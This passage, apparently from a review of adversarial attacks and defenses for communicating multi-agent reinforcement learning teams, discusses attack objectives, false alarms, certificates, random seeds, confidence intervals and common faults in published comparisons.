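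The second column is for attacks on about 25% of steps. The last rule changed the victim's action every time but caused almost no collisions, because its attacks came at harmless moments. Reporting only how often an attack changed the victim's action could therefore be badly misleading.

The objective also affects the timing of the attack. When the gradient method attacked a quarter of the steps, it lowered the reward from −28.2 to only −31.1 with the usual objective, but to −169.8 with the weighted one. The car has only one alternative action, so both objectives push it in the same direction, and the difference probably comes from which steps they select. If the preferred action leads by $g$, the gradient with respect to this lead has size $1/(1+e^g)$ for the usual objective and $e^g/(1+e^g)$ for the weighted one. At $g=3$, these are about 0.05 and 0.95. The weighted objective therefore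 selects steps where the car strongly prefers one action, whereas the usual objective selects steps where the two actions are nearly tied.

Ranking the messages did at least as well as random selection in 29 of 30 combinations of task, communication method and attack frequency. The full set of methods improved the attack in half of the combinations. No rule was best in all of them, so a designer should try several.

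The attacks did much less damage to teams that used RIAL, a method in which agents learn to choose from a few fixed messages. In the large Traffic Junction, no attack caused more than 0.67 collisions per episode. But neighboring RIAL messages are 2 apart and the attacker could move a message by at most 1, so it could never turn one valid message into another. The result is therefore weak evidence about an attacker that replaces messages completely.

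In a navigation task, several attacks raised the team's reward from 1.56 to about 2.0 when they altered a quarter of the steps. This suggests that the team had not learned the task well. A designer who sees this result should improve the team before testing any defense.

Standen and colleagues attacked only undefended teams. Against a defended team, their attacker would also need to calculate gradients through the defense. This doesn't work for a majority vote, because its result stays constant under most small changes and then switches abruptly. The gradients would mostly be zero, which would make the defense look safer than it is. An attacker trained by reinforcement learning, like the one Sun and colleagues used, avoids this problem because it needs only the victim's reward.

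### False alarms, certificates and delay

The team's score doesn't show why a defense makes the team perform worse, so the designer should also count how often the defense rejects honest messages when nobody attacks. The designer should separately count rejected messages containing information that only the sender has, because a defense that rejects only 2% of honest messages could still be useless if it rejects these.

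A defense can detect faulty messages reliably and still bring little benefit. In the picture task, Mitchell and colleagues' filter consistently gave low weights to messages from a faulty sender but removed only 33% of the extra loss. The fault had raised the loss by less than 5%, so there was little to recover.

For a defense with a certificate, the designer should report the share of steps for which the certificate holds, both with and without an attack. The designer should also report the share of episodes that are certified at every step, because Sun and colleagues' bound on the return for discrete actions covers only those episodes. If 99% of steps are certified and the steps are independent, only about 13% of 200-step episodes are fully certified.

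The designer should measure the defense's computation time on the hardware that the agents will use. The slowest decisions matter as well as the average, because a vehicle that receives new sensor data every 100 milliseconds can't use a result that arrives after 150. The simplest way to account for slow decisions is to include the delay in the simulation, so that they lower the defended team's scores.

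### Random seeds and confidence intervals

Training the same method twice with different random seeds gives two different policies, and one may be much more robust than the other. Testing a single policy in more episodes does not reveal this difference. Yu and colleagues ran 500 test episodes for each setting but trained only five models, so their sample size for comparing training methods is five.

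The error bars in the plots show one standard error, which is the standard deviation across models divided by the square root of the number of models. With five models, a 95% confidence interval extends 2.78 standard errors in each direction, so the error bars make the results look more certain than they are. With 20 models, the interval would extend only 2.09 standard errors, and the standard error itself would be about half as large.

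An interval can also be implausibly narrow. Xue and colleagues report one defended score as 41.75 ± 0.00 over five seeds. Five separately trained teams would almost never get such similar scores, so the interval probably leaves out most of the variation between training runs.

The retained benefit and the break-even rate also need intervals. The designer can calculate both measures many times from randomly resampled training runs and report the range that contains 95% of the results. If the clean loss and the attacked gain are both close to zero, the break-even rate will vary widely, and it is more informative to report the loss and the gain separately.

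### Common faults in published comparisons

The studies discussed here contain many useful results, but most lack at least one of the measurements a designer needs.

| Fault | Example | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| No clean score with the defense on | Xue and colleagues give none for their filter in their text and tables | The cost of the defense is unknown |
| No attacker trained against the defense | Yu and colleagues used four preset attacks | The defense may have a weakness that none of them exploits |
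| No team without communication | Yu and colleagues' comparison has none | Nobody can calculate the retained benefit |
| Main results only in plots | Yu and colleagues' completion times | Readers can only estimate the costs |
| Attacker training that stops early | Xue and colleagues stopped at a preset return in Predator Prey | The damage partly reflects the researchers' choice |
| A rival method outside its design limits | Yu and colleagues often gave the voting method more corrupted messages than it can outvote | The rival looks worse than it would within its limits |
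| Percentages with different bases | Mitchell and colleagues compare a loss increase of 29% with one of "at least 678%" | The second figure is the whole loss as a share of the original; the increase was 578% |
| Scores on different scales | Xue and colleagues' defended team scored −4.08 with one attacker and −0.70 with two in the easy Traffic Junction | The second attacker appears to help the team |

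These studies also lack a shared benchmark. Their tasks often have the same names, but the versions of FoodCollector and Predator Prey differ in team size, rules and scoring.

Using the same task rules is not enough to make two papers' scores comparable. Xue et al. and Standen et al. both ran a large version of Traffic Junction with up to 20 cars and the same penalties. Standen et al.'s team scored −28.2 without an attack, far worse than the −9.33 that Xue et al.'s defended team scored under attack. The teams used different communication methods and training, so this gap is not evidence of how well the defense works. Vehicle research has shared datasets, such as VeReMi NextGen, but the traffic in them is recorded and cannot react to a defense. To choose between two defenses, a designer has to run both on the same task.
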